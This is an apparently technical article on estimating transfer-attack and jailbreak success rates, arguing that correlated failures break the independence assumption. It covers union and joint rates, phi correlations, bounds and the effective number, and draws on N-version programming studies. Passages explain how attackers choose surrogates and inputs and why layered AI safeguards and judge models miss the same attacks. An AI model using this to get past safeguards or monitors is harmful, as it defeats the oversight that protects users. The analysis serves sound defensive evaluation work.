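# Correlated failures and the independence assumption in transfer-attack estimates

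## Transfer attacks and how their success is counted

A transfer attack is a way of fooling a machine-learning model without seeing inside it. The attacker takes a model they can inspect, the surrogate, and works out how to alter an input so that the surrogate gets it wrong. They then send the altered input to the target, the model they want to fool and cannot inspect. An input changed on purpose to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output is called an adversarial example, and the procedure for changing it is the attack method. Transfer attacks are of practical interest because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example built on one model also works on another, even one with a different architecture or training data.

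Anyone who runs a model that accepts inputs from outsiders will want to know how likely a transfer attack is to succeed. The evidence is usually a list of success rates, one for each surrogate or attack method. Combining these rates into a single probability by multiplication is correct only if the attacks succeed and fail independently of one another. They usually don't, because some inputs are easier to attack than others across many methods and models.

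In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used downloaded image classifiers as surrogates to alter a photograph of a pug so that a classifier would label it a sea lion. They then submitted it to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing anything about its model or training data. The service had returned labels such as "pug" and "adorable" for the original photograph, but it returned "sea seal" and "ocean" for the altered one.

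For language models, the usual adversarial example is a jailbreak, a prompt worded to make the model go along with a request it should refuse. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), AutoDAN, a program that generates jailbreaks, produced a prompt against a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the same prompt drew an unsafe response from OPT-125m, a model more than 500 times smaller. OPT-125m had no refusal training, so it is a fairly easy target. Many jailbreaks fail to transfer. In the tests of *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, the attack method that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average. According to *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), whether a jailbreak transfers depends on how strong it is on the surrogate and how similarly the two models represent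 text internally.

### Early findings

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and reported that they transfer between models in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs almost imperceptibly, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture printed in the paper "ostrich". They studied transfer mostly with handwritten digits. They distorted the digits until one small model got every one wrong, then tested other models on the same distorted digits. Their error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair of models.

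Some of that error comes from mistakes the models make without any attack. One of the models, a heavily constrained linear classifier, misclassified 21.2% of the undistorted training digits. Its error rate was 21.1% on digits distorted to fool one of the neural networks. Without the baseline, that figure could be mistaken for a one-in-five transfer rate.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that attacks can transfer even when the surrogate and target are different kinds of model. When they built adversarial digits on a logistic regression, a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of them and a decision tree 87.42%. A deep neural network was the most resistant, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which kind of model, including its own, the examples were built on. They also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and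 Google, using a logistic regression surrogate trained on the target's answers to 800 queries. The Amazon classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and the Google one 88.94%.

Liu and colleagues tested transfer attacks on photographs in 1,000 categories and distinguished two goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the wrong label the attacker chose. Untargeted examples built on a single surrogate fooled the other networks on 61% to 95% of 100 images. Targeted examples made another network output the chosen label on at most 4%. To improve on this, they introduced the ensemble attack, which optimises one adversarial example against several surrogates at once.

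### The attack success rate

Nearly all of these figures are versions of one quantity, the attack success rate (ASR): the share of inputs on which an attack fools a given model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, write it as

ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ]

Here n is the number of adversarial examples, xᵢ′ is the i-th of them, yᵢ is its correct label and f is the target. The bracket equals 1 when the target's output differs from the correct label, and 0 otherwise.

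Their paper reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks on image classifiers and runs them through a common test, so it gives a fair picture of current practice. In the standard set-up, they take 1,000 images and build adversarial examples on one surrogate (ResNet-50, a convolutional network), changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range. They then test these examples on seven other ordinary classifiers and five defended ones. All twelve are held-out models, meaning that they are used only for testing.

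Success rates vary widely with the target. MI-FGSM, a common baseline that adds momentum to a series of small gradient steps, fools the convolutional network VGG-16 on 57.9% of the images and the vision transformer ViT on 14.5%. OPS, the best untargeted method in the benchmark, starts from the same surrogate and reaches 90.6% on ViT. A transfer rate therefore applies to a specific combination of method, surrogate and target.

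Small choices in how success is counted also change the figures. Wang and colleagues' averages include the surrogate, on which most methods score close to 100%. MI-FGSM averages 38.3% with the surrogate included and 33.1% without it. They also warn that some studies test adversarial images as raw floating-point numbers, although a real attacker would usually have to save them as PNG or JPG files. They found that some newer methods do worse than an older baseline under equal conditions, which they attribute to unfair comparisons in the literature.

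Papers also differ, less visibly, in the denominator they use for the success rate. Wang and colleagues divide by all the adversarial examples they tested. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define a "fooling rate" over only those examples that already fool the surrogate. Suppose the target misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images before the attack and 460 after it, including the original 100. Suppose 800 of the altered images fool the surrogate, and 440 of those also fool the target. The success rate is then 46% by the first definition, 40% by the second and 55% by the third. Liu and colleagues avoided part of the problem by choosing only images that all five of their networks classified correctly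 before the attack.

Jailbreaks have no correct label to compare a response with, so a person, a simple string search or another language model has to judge whether the response counts as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call whoever or whatever does this the judge, and it can be wrong. They also point out that studies aggregate results differently. A one-shot ASR scores one response per prompt, whereas a "Top-1" ASR draws several responses and scores the most promising one. Both appear in print as "attack success rate". *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticizes a similar inconsistency in image research, where some studies report the ASR at a fixed limit on the perturbation and others report the median size of perturbation an attack needs.

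### The success matrix

An ASR is an average over inputs, so it doesn't show which inputs each attack succeeded on, and that information matters most for combining attacks. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM and a later method called PC-I-FGSM both average 38.3%. Both also score 17.9%, or 179 of 1,000 images, on HGD, a defence that cleans up the image before classifying it. If they are the same 179 images, an attacker who has both methods is no better off than with one. If no image appears in both sets, the attacker can fool the defence on 358. The published rates are consistent with either case and with any amount of overlap in between. Heavy overlap seems more likely because PC-I-FGSM builds on existing attack methods, but this is only a guess.

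To settle it one needs the outcomes before averaging. Put them in a table with one row per input and one column per attempt, where an attempt may be a surrogate, an attack method or a repeated run. Enter 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This table is the success matrix, and everything that follows works with it. Here is an invented one with four inputs and three attack methods:

| Input | Method A | Method B | Method C |
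|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ASR | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Methods A, B and C each fool the target on two of the four inputs, a success rate of 50%. The union rate, the share of inputs on which at least one attempt succeeds, depends on which methods are combined. It is 50% for A with B, because they succeed on the same two inputs, and 100% for A with C, because together they succeed on all four.

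Papers on defences often listed the error rate under each attack and treated the highest as the worst case. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argued against this with an even smaller matrix of two inputs and two attacks. Each attack fools the model only on the input where the other fails, so each has an error rate of 50%, but together they reach 100%. With n inputs and n attacks, each of which works on a different single input, the highest individual rate is 1/n and the union rate is 1. Goodfellow recommends picking the best attack for each input before averaging.

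*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends the same, but adds that in practice the single worst attack often comes very close to the per-input worst case. If so, real attacks look more like A and B than like A and C, because the strongest attack mostly succeeds on the same inputs as the weaker ones. The remark is about evaluations of defences in general and the paper gives no figures with it, so it can't replace a measurement on transfer attacks, but it is a reason not to expect complementary attacks by default.

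### Four meanings of "the probability of success"

A matrix is only useful once it is clear what its columns hold and what one should count in them. People who ask for the probability that a transfer attack succeeds may have any of these in mind:

- The attacker sends one adversarial example to one unseen target. The natural estimate is a column average, taken from a held-out model that resembles the target.
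- The attacker has several adversarial examples made from the same input and needs at least one of them to fool one target. The columns are the examples, and the answer is the union rate.
- The attacker has one adversarial example that must fool every model in a set. The columns are the models, all of which receive the same altered input. The answer is the share of rows that contain only 1s.
- The attacker builds a fresh adversarial example against each model, always starting from the same input, and wants to know whether all the models fall. The columns are again the models and the count is again of rows full of 1s, but each entry comes from a different adversarial example.

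The last two counts are joint rates, meaning the share of inputs on which every member of a set fails. A model fails when it is fooled, so the joint rate for a set of models is the share of rows that are all 1s. An attempt fails when it fools no model, so the joint rate for a set of attempts is the share of rows that are all 0s, which equals 1 minus the union rate.

Counting an attack as successful if any one of several candidates works assumes that the attacker can keep trying, and Goodfellow discusses when that is realistic. An attacker who can query the target can send every candidate and keep whichever works, though the operator may ban an account that seems to be probing. An attacker with only one attempt must choose a candidate beforehand, such as the one that fools the most surrogates, so the relevant success rate is that of one example against one target.

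The requirement to fool every model matters to a defender who runs several models to check one another. Papernot and colleagues tested a milder requirement, in which five classifiers of different kinds voted and the most frequent answer won. The vote was still wrong on 44.14% of the adversarial examples they had built on the logistic regression.

Two models can be vulnerable on exactly the same inputs and still share few adversarial examples, so the success rate for fresh attacks on each model can be much higher than the rate at which a single example fools them all. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, two of the networks had the same layout and differed only in width. A fresh attack on either network succeeded on every digit, by construction, so by that count both networks failed together 100% of the time. Of the examples built on the narrower network, 6.6% also fooled the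 wider one, and 20.3% transferred in the other direction. Because each example already fooled the network it was built on, these are also the rates at which the same altered digit fooled both.

Estimating success across several attempts or several models by multiplying column averages means assuming that, for an input picked at random, knowing the outcome of one attempt does not change the odds for any of the others.

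## The independence calculation and how correlation changes it

Suppose an attacker has ten attempts at each input, and each attempt succeeds on 20% of inputs. If the outcomes are independent, the second attempt fails on 80% of the inputs that survived the first, the third fails on 80% of those that survived both, and so on. All ten fail on 0.8¹⁰ of the inputs, about 10.7%, and at least one succeeds on the other 89.3%. For k attempts with success rates p₁ to p_k, the same reasoning gives the independence estimate of the union rate:

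union = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

When every rate equals p, this becomes 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use this form to show that a jailbreak with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts through repetition alone. They caution that the calculation may not describe requests that differ in difficulty.

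If the attack has to fool every model in a set, the rates themselves are multiplied. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which the attack fools model i. The independence estimate of the joint rate is then

joint = p₁p₂…p_k = ∏pᵢ

For ten models at 0.2 each, this is 0.2¹⁰, or about one input in ten million.

Defenders use the second formula to argue for stacking safeguards. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the claim behind defence in depth is that the chance of an attack getting past every layer equals the product of the layers' miss rates, if the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this to ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1 and gets a joint failure probability of one in ten billion. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, multiplies estimated bypass rates in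 the same way, but warns that layers which all depend on understanding a message's meaning are likely to miss the same attacks.

### The exact result for two attempts

With two columns of a success matrix, one extra number is enough to replace the assumption. That number is φ, the correlation coefficient between the columns:

φ = (joint − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here "joint" is the share of rows with a 1 in both columns. The numerator is the difference between that share and the independence estimate, and the denominator scales it so that identical columns have φ = 1. Rearranging gives

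joint = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

union = p₁ + p₂ − joint

Both equations are exact. If φ is 0.25 for two of the ten attempts, the square root is 0.16, so both attempts succeed on 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 8% of inputs, twice the 4% that independence predicts. At least one of the two succeeds on 32% of inputs instead of 36%.

Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, note that φ stays the same if both columns swap their 1s and 0s. The first equation therefore also gives the share of inputs on which both attempts fail, with 1 − p in place of each p. They also show that φ can't always take every value between −1 and 1. For rates of 0.3 and 0.2, φ can only range from −0.327 to 0.763, and a value of −1 would imply a joint probability of −0.123. For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, warn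 against comparing raw φ between pairs whose rates differ. They add that the equation requires both columns to refer to the same input, so it doesn't apply if an attacker writes a new prompt for each safeguard.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether multiplying miss rates predicts joint misses in systems that check an AI agent's actions before they run. The test set contained 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them, so independence predicts that both would miss 1.1%. Both missed 5.2%. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, and when it was paired with one of the judges, the predicted joint miss rate was 1.4% and the observed rate was 1.3%. Putting these figures into the equation gives a φ of about 0.43 for the two judges and about −0.01 for the judge and the rules. Multiplication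 underestimated the two judges' joint miss rate by a factor of almost five but was nearly right for the judge and the rules, although the individual miss rates were similar. Nobody was adapting the actions to get past the checks, so the result is little guide to how the checks would perform against a deliberate attacker.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

Often the only figures available are the separate rates, with no φ. They still set limits:

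max pᵢ ≤ union ≤ min(1, Σpᵢ)

max(0, Σpᵢ − (k − 1)) ≤ joint ≤ min pᵢ

The union is at least as large as the highest single rate because extra attempts never undo a success. It equals the sum of the rates if no two attempts succeed on the same input. The joint rate can't exceed the lowest single rate because the attack has to succeed on every model. The attack fails on model i for a share 1 − pᵢ of inputs, so the share on which it fails against at least one model is at most the sum of these shares. The joint rate is therefore at least 1 minus that sum.

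*Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves both pairs of limits for any number of events. *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2016) shows that a joint probability can take any value between its limits, so narrowing the range requires more information than the separate rates.

In the running example, the limits are nearly useless because they only place the union between 0.2 and 1, and the joint rate for ten models between 0 and 0.2. The limits are closer together for two attempts. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, two methods each fooled the HGD defence on 179 of 1,000 images, so at least one method succeeded on between 179 and 358 images. The independence estimate is 326, near the top of that range.

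The limits on a joint rate are tighter when the individual rates are high. Of the adversarial digits that Papernot and colleagues crafted using a logistic regression model, 91.43% fooled the support vector machine and 87.42% fooled the decision tree, so between 78.85% and 87.42% must have fooled both. Multiplying the two rates gives 79.93%, which is at most 7.5 percentage points from the true joint rate.

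When failure rates are low, their product is close to the lowest possible joint failure rate, so it can overestimate the true rate only slightly but can underestimate it greatly. Suppose one attack in a thousand gets past all ten safeguards for a common reason, and the safeguards otherwise fail independently, with each one's overall failure rate still at 0.1. The joint failure rate is then about 0.001, ten million times the product. But φ between any two safeguards is only about 0.009, and distinguishing that from zero would take tens of thousands of test inputs. A pairwise test that finds no correlation is therefore weak evidence that the ten rates can be multiplied.

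### The direction of the error

When successes are positively correlated, they fall on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. Repeated successes on one input don't raise the probability that at least one attack works, so the independence estimate of that probability is too high. The overlap does raise the probability that all the models fail together, or that all the defences miss the attack, so the independence estimate is too low for those events. Multiplying probabilities as if they were independent therefore makes attackers too optimistic about having many attempts and defenders too optimistic about having many layers.

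Negative correlation reverses both errors. Suppose exactly two of the ten attempts succeed on each input, with every pair of attempts equally common. Each attempt still succeeds on 20% of inputs, but at least one succeeds on every input, so the union is 1 instead of the 0.893 expected under independence. The φ between any two attempts is about −0.11. If the columns were models, the joint rate would be 0, because all ten never succeed on the same input.

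For two events, the sign of φ alone narrows the possible range of the joint probability. If the correlation is positive, the joint probability lies between the product of the two probabilities and the smaller of them. If it is negative, the product is the upper limit. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (2025) uses this to tighten its bounds.

With three or more attempts, the independence estimate can be too low even if φ is positive for every pair. Suppose three attempts are made on each of five inputs. Only one attempt succeeds on each of the first three inputs, a different one each time, and all three succeed on the other two. Each attempt then succeeds on 60% of inputs and every pair has a φ of about 0.17, but the union is 100%, above the independence estimate of 93.6%.

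The independence calculation never underestimates the attacker's chance of at least one success if the correlation comes only from shared difficulty. This means that attempts on any given input are independent, and that inputs which are easier for one attempt are never harder for another. In the simplest case, each of n attempts on an input succeeds with the same probability p, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This function is convex in p, so its average over a mixture of easy and hard inputs is at least as high as its value at the average p, which is the failure probability that the independence calculation gives.

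### Ten attempts on easy and hard inputs

Now suppose the inputs in the running example differ. On half of them, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, independently of the others. On the other half, every attempt fails. The average success rate is still 0.2, so a list of success rates looks the same as before.

Ten attempts all fail on an easy input with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once on almost all the easy inputs and on none of the hard ones:

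union = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰) = 0.497

The independence estimate was 0.893. Further attempts barely help, because the union can never exceed 0.5.

Any two attempts both succeed on 0.5 × 0.4² = 8% of inputs, compared with 4% under independence. Dividing the difference by 0.2 × 0.8 gives φ = 0.25. A moderate correlation between pairs can therefore occur alongside an error of 40 percentage points in the estimated probability that at least one attempt succeeds.

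If the ten columns are models, the attack fools all of them on

joint = 0.5 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005

of inputs. This is about one in 19,000, and it is 512 times the independence estimate of one in ten million. The factor of 512 is 2⁹: doubling the rate on the easy half multiplies the product by 2¹⁰, and having only half the inputs divides it by 2.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) gives the general formula for jailbreaks. If requests differ in their chance p of yielding to an attempt, and attempts on the same request are independent, the expected share of requests on which all k attempts succeed is the average of pᵏ over the requests. The independence estimate instead averages p first, then raises that average to the power k. The paper uses the all-succeed rate to measure how reliable a jailbreak is, and contrasts it with the usual practice of counting a request as broken after one success. Real inputs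 have more than two levels of difficulty, but replacing the two groups with a continuous range changes the figures, not the mechanism.

The attacker can also learn from the outcomes. Before any attempt, the chance of success is 0.2. One success shows that the input is in the easy half, so the next attempt succeeds with probability 0.4. A failure is weaker evidence, because attempts on easy inputs also fail 60% of the time. After one failure, the chance of success falls to 0.15, and after ten it is about 0.002. If the attempts were independent, it would stay at 0.2. An attacker who has failed ten times should therefore move to a different input if the goal allows it.

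The product formula is also correct when each attempt uses a new input drawn at random, because every attempt then has the average chance of success and the outcomes are independent. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes a stream of different harmful prompts from repeated attempts on one prompt. Ten attempts on ten random inputs have an 89.3% chance of at least one success, even if half of all inputs are immune, while ten attempts on one random input have a 49.7% chance. The formula therefore overstates the risk for someone defending a particular request, but it can be correct for someone who counts any breach as a failure.

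A second model or safeguard can still help when failures are correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed show that adding a safeguard lowers the attack's success rate whenever it blocks something the first one lets through. In the example, a second model withstands 60% of the attacks that fool the first, compared with 80% under independence.

### The effective number of attempts

A common shorthand for dependence is to say that n correlated items are worth a smaller number of independent ones:

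n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

The formula comes from survey statistics and concerns the variance of an average. If n columns each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)φ)/n. The average of m independent columns has variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives n_eff, which approaches 1/φ as n grows.

Researchers use the effective-number formula to describe panels of language models that judge other models' answers. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges with a mean φ of 0.391 have an effective number of 2.18. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges with a mean correlation of 0.21 have an effective number of about 3.5. Hossain and colleagues warn that this figure summarizes lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The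 formula isn't designed for a union rate either, because a union rate isn't an average.

At first sight the running example suggests that it works anyway. Ten attempts with φ = 0.25 have an effective number of 3.08, and 1 − 0.8^3.08 is 0.497, the correct union to three decimal places. With a different number of attempts, the agreement disappears:

| Attempts | Union under independence | True union | Effective number | Union from effective number |
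|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.320 | 1.60 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.461 | 2.50 | 0.428 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.497 | 3.08 | 0.497 |
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.500 | 3.48 | 0.540 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 3.88 | 0.580 |

The estimate starts below the true union, matches it only by coincidence at about ten attempts, and eventually rises above the true union's upper limit.

The result also depends on how difficulty is distributed across inputs. Suppose that attacks always succeed on one input in 17, and that each attempt on the others succeeds with probability 0.15. The average success rate is again 0.2 and φ is again 0.25, so the effective number for ten attempts is still 3.08. But the true probability that at least one attempt succeeds is now 0.815. The probability that an attack succeeds on all ten models is about one in 17, compared with one in 19,000 in the previous example. Success rates and pairwise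 correlations do not determine the result for ten attempts, so no formula that uses only those figures can be right in general.

The formula fails for joint rates even in the original two-group example. Raising 0.2 to the power 3.08 gives a joint rate of 0.007 for ten models, which is about 135 times too high. The independence estimate was 512 times too low, so the correction overshoots and still leaves a large error.

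Kohli's data allow a similar check on real models. Nine judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Multiplying their separate error rates predicts 0.04 items, while raising their geometric mean error rate to the power of the effective number, 2.18, predicts about 86. All nine were right on 290 items, where multiplication predicts 29 and the effective number about 424. Multiplication badly underestimates how often the judges are all right or all wrong, and the effective number overestimates it.

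Yang defines the effective number differently, as the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate if each had the geometric mean miss rate of the real layers. For the two judges who each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, it is about 1.3. This number reproduces the joint rate by construction, so it describes a result that someone has already measured. In the running example, it is 3.08 when the event counted is ten attempts all failing and 6.12 when it is ten models all being fooled, so one success matrix can have two effective numbers.

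### Correlation with the target and among surrogates

Correlation between attempts reduces what an attacker gains from making more of them. Correlation between a surrogate and the target has the opposite effect, because it lets the attacker predict the target's behaviour. Suppose an adversarial example fools the surrogate on a share s of inputs and the target on a share t. Dividing the two-attempt joint rate by s gives the target's rate among the inputs that worked on the surrogate:

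P(target fooled | surrogate fooled) = t + φ√(t(1 − t)(1 − s)/s)

With both rates at 0.2 and φ at 0.25, an input that worked on the surrogate has a 0.4 chance of working on the target. An attacker who can choose among many inputs can therefore double the success rate by sending only those that worked on the surrogate. If the attacker needs one particular input to work, testing it on the surrogate only gives a better estimate of its chances.

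The surrogate used to build the example is a poor filter. Most attack methods fool it almost every time, so s is close to 1 and the second term is close to 0. The attacker learns more by testing the finished example on another model that they can run but did not use to build it.

A surrogate that resembles the target can also raise t itself. Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that similar models share more of their vulnerable regions, so examples built on one are more likely to work on the other. Their argument is conceptual and includes no new measurements, but it fits what Angell and colleagues found for jailbreaks.

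A second surrogate is a less useful check if its results tend to match the first's. In the two-group example, one success shows that the input is easy, so the target's chance of being fooled stays at 0.4 whether or not further surrogates are fooled.

The effective number is useful here, because the attacker is averaging. Let every surrogate have correlation φ_T with the target and φ_S with every other surrogate, and let them all have the same success rate. If the attacker scores each input by the share of n surrogates that it fools, the correlation between that score and the target's outcome is

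φ_T × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)φ_S))

The quantity under the square root is the effective number of surrogates. With φ_T and φ_S both at 0.25, one surrogate gives a correlation of 0.25 and ten give 0.44, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.5. If the ten surrogates were uncorrelated with one another but each had the same correlation with the target, they would give 0.79.

Correlation also affects how a defender should test a model. Cox and Bunzel note that a second surrogate adds less to a test if its vulnerable regions overlap with those of the first. They recommend including at least one surrogate very similar to the target and at least one quite different from it. For ensemble attacks, *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also recommends using more surrogates and making them more diverse, based on a proof that does not require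 the surrogates to be independent.

The more closely an attacker's surrogates resemble the target, the less they can differ from one another. A correlation can't exceed 1, so in the formula above, nφ_T² can't exceed 1 + (n − 1)φ_S. Ten surrogates that each correlate at 0.7 with the target must therefore correlate at 0.43 or more with one another.

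## Why different models fail on the same inputs

Engineers who build safety-critical software faced the independence assumption long before anyone attacked a neural network. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer. The idea comes from hardware, where duplicate parts tend to wear out at different times, so multiplying their failure rates often gives a good estimate of how often they fail together. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so how much extra versions help depends on whether separate teams make mistakes that show up on different inputs.

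### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that writing programs separately doesn't make their failures independent. They considered the population of programs that programmers might write to a given specification, and defined θ(x) as the share that fail on input x. A program picked at random then fails on x with probability θ(x), and two programs picked separately both fail with probability θ(x)², so their failures on any given input are independent.

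In use, the input varies too. Averaged over inputs, one program fails with probability E[θ] and two fail together with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the independence estimate. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes failures positively correlated, even if the programmers worked separately.

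Eckhardt and Lee use two coins to show how outcomes can be correlated even when neither affects the other. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and both are tossed under the same condition. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that multiplication gives. Seeing one coin land tails makes it more likely that the second condition holds, and therefore that the other coin lands tails too.

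To apply the model to attacks, replace the programs with models and let θ(x) be the share of models that an attack on input x fools. Or replace them with attempts on one target, and let θ(x) be the share of attempts that succeed. Either way E[θ] is the average attack success rate, and the average of a row in the success matrix is an estimate of θ for that input. The chance that two attempts both fail is (1 − E[θ])² + Var(θ), because θ and 1 − θ have the same variance. The correlation between two columns picked at random is

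φ = Var(θ) / (E[θ](1 − E[θ]))

In the earlier example with easy and hard inputs, the variance of θ is 0.04 and φ is 0.25. For more than two attempts, one needs the whole distribution of θ, not just its variance. Researchers sometimes approximate this distribution by fitting a standard one, such as a Beta distribution.

A low failure rate is not evidence that programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee work through an example using a distribution they chose because it seemed plausible, as nobody had measured a real one. In it, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, each of the rest causes at most 10% of programs to fail, and the average failure rate is 0.0002. From their figures, two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if failures were independent, although the correlation between their failures (φ) is only 0.03. A majority vote needs 17 programs to get its failure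 rate below one in a billion, instead of the five it would need under independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for extremely reliable systems no experiment could justify the independence assumption, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

Adding voters can even raise the system's failure rate. On an input where θ(x) is above 0.5, most of the population fails, so a larger panel is more likely to return a wrong majority. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure rate falls as versions are added, up to seven, and then rises. A defender who lets several models vote has the same problem with any altered input that fools more than half of the models they might have chosen, and they can't tell from the average attack success rate how many such inputs there are.

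When applied to neural networks, the result describes the average pair drawn from a population, so a particular pair can still have no failures in common. The "difficulty" θ(x) depends on the population as well as the input. It may be high because the input is inherently hard or because many networks in the population inherited the same mistake. A picture that is difficult for convolutional networks may be easy for transformers, and a mixed population would give a third value.

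### Mixing methods with different weak points

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. Let θ_A(x) be the failure probability of a version built by method A and θ_B(x) that of a version built by method B. The same averaging gives

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

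The variance is now replaced by a covariance, which can be negative. If A tends to fail on inputs that B handles well, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

An attacker can gain a lot by adding a second method that succeeds on different inputs. The earlier attack method succeeds with probability 0.4 on half the inputs and never on the other half, so ten attempts with it succeed at least once on 49.7% of inputs. If a second method has the two halves swapped, the covariance is −0.04, and five attempts with each method succeed at least once on 92.2% of inputs, which is more than the 89.3% that independence predicts. If the second method instead works on the same half as the first, the attacker gains nothing by switching to it.

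Littlewood and Miller also show that using diverse methods lowers the probability of joint failure. This follows because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, so E[θ_A θ_B] is at most the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than an A pair and a B pair do on average. The same argument applies to failed attacks, so if two attack methods do equally well when repeated, one attempt with each is at least as good as two attempts with either.

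Mixing methods can also lower an attacker's chance of success. Suppose method A succeeds with probability 0.5 on every input and method B with probability 0.1. Two attempts with A both fail on 25% of inputs, while one attempt with each fails on 45%. The best choice therefore depends on how strong the methods are as well as how much their failures overlap. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to divide versions among methods for certain systems that need only one working version. An attacker who needs only one success is in the same position. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule that avoids assumptions nobody could check in practice.

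Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) used a closely related model in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* to study several techniques for finding faults in the same software. They too found that the combined result depends on how the techniques' strengths interact. Combining attack methods is much the same problem, with vulnerable inputs in place of faults.

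*The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014), a survey, distinguishes random diversity, where teams working separately are free to do as they like, from enforced diversity, where they must use different algorithms or data structures. It also cites studies in which off-the-shelf database and web servers had very few failures in common, so low overlap does occur in real systems. For someone choosing surrogates or attack methods, though, different names or architectures are only a hint that the covariance between their failures is small.

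### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write programs that decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program.

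Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a carefully checked reference program. A program failed a test if any of its 241 output values was wrong. Twenty-three programs passed more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed.

At least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 such tests, given their individual failure rates. The observed number was about ten times that and about 100 standard deviations above it. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

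The overlap was very uneven, and programs from different universities failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed on only 71 tests, and two of the California programs also failed on all 71. If failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be about 0.03 with one of them and 0.1 with the other. Many other pairs never failed together.

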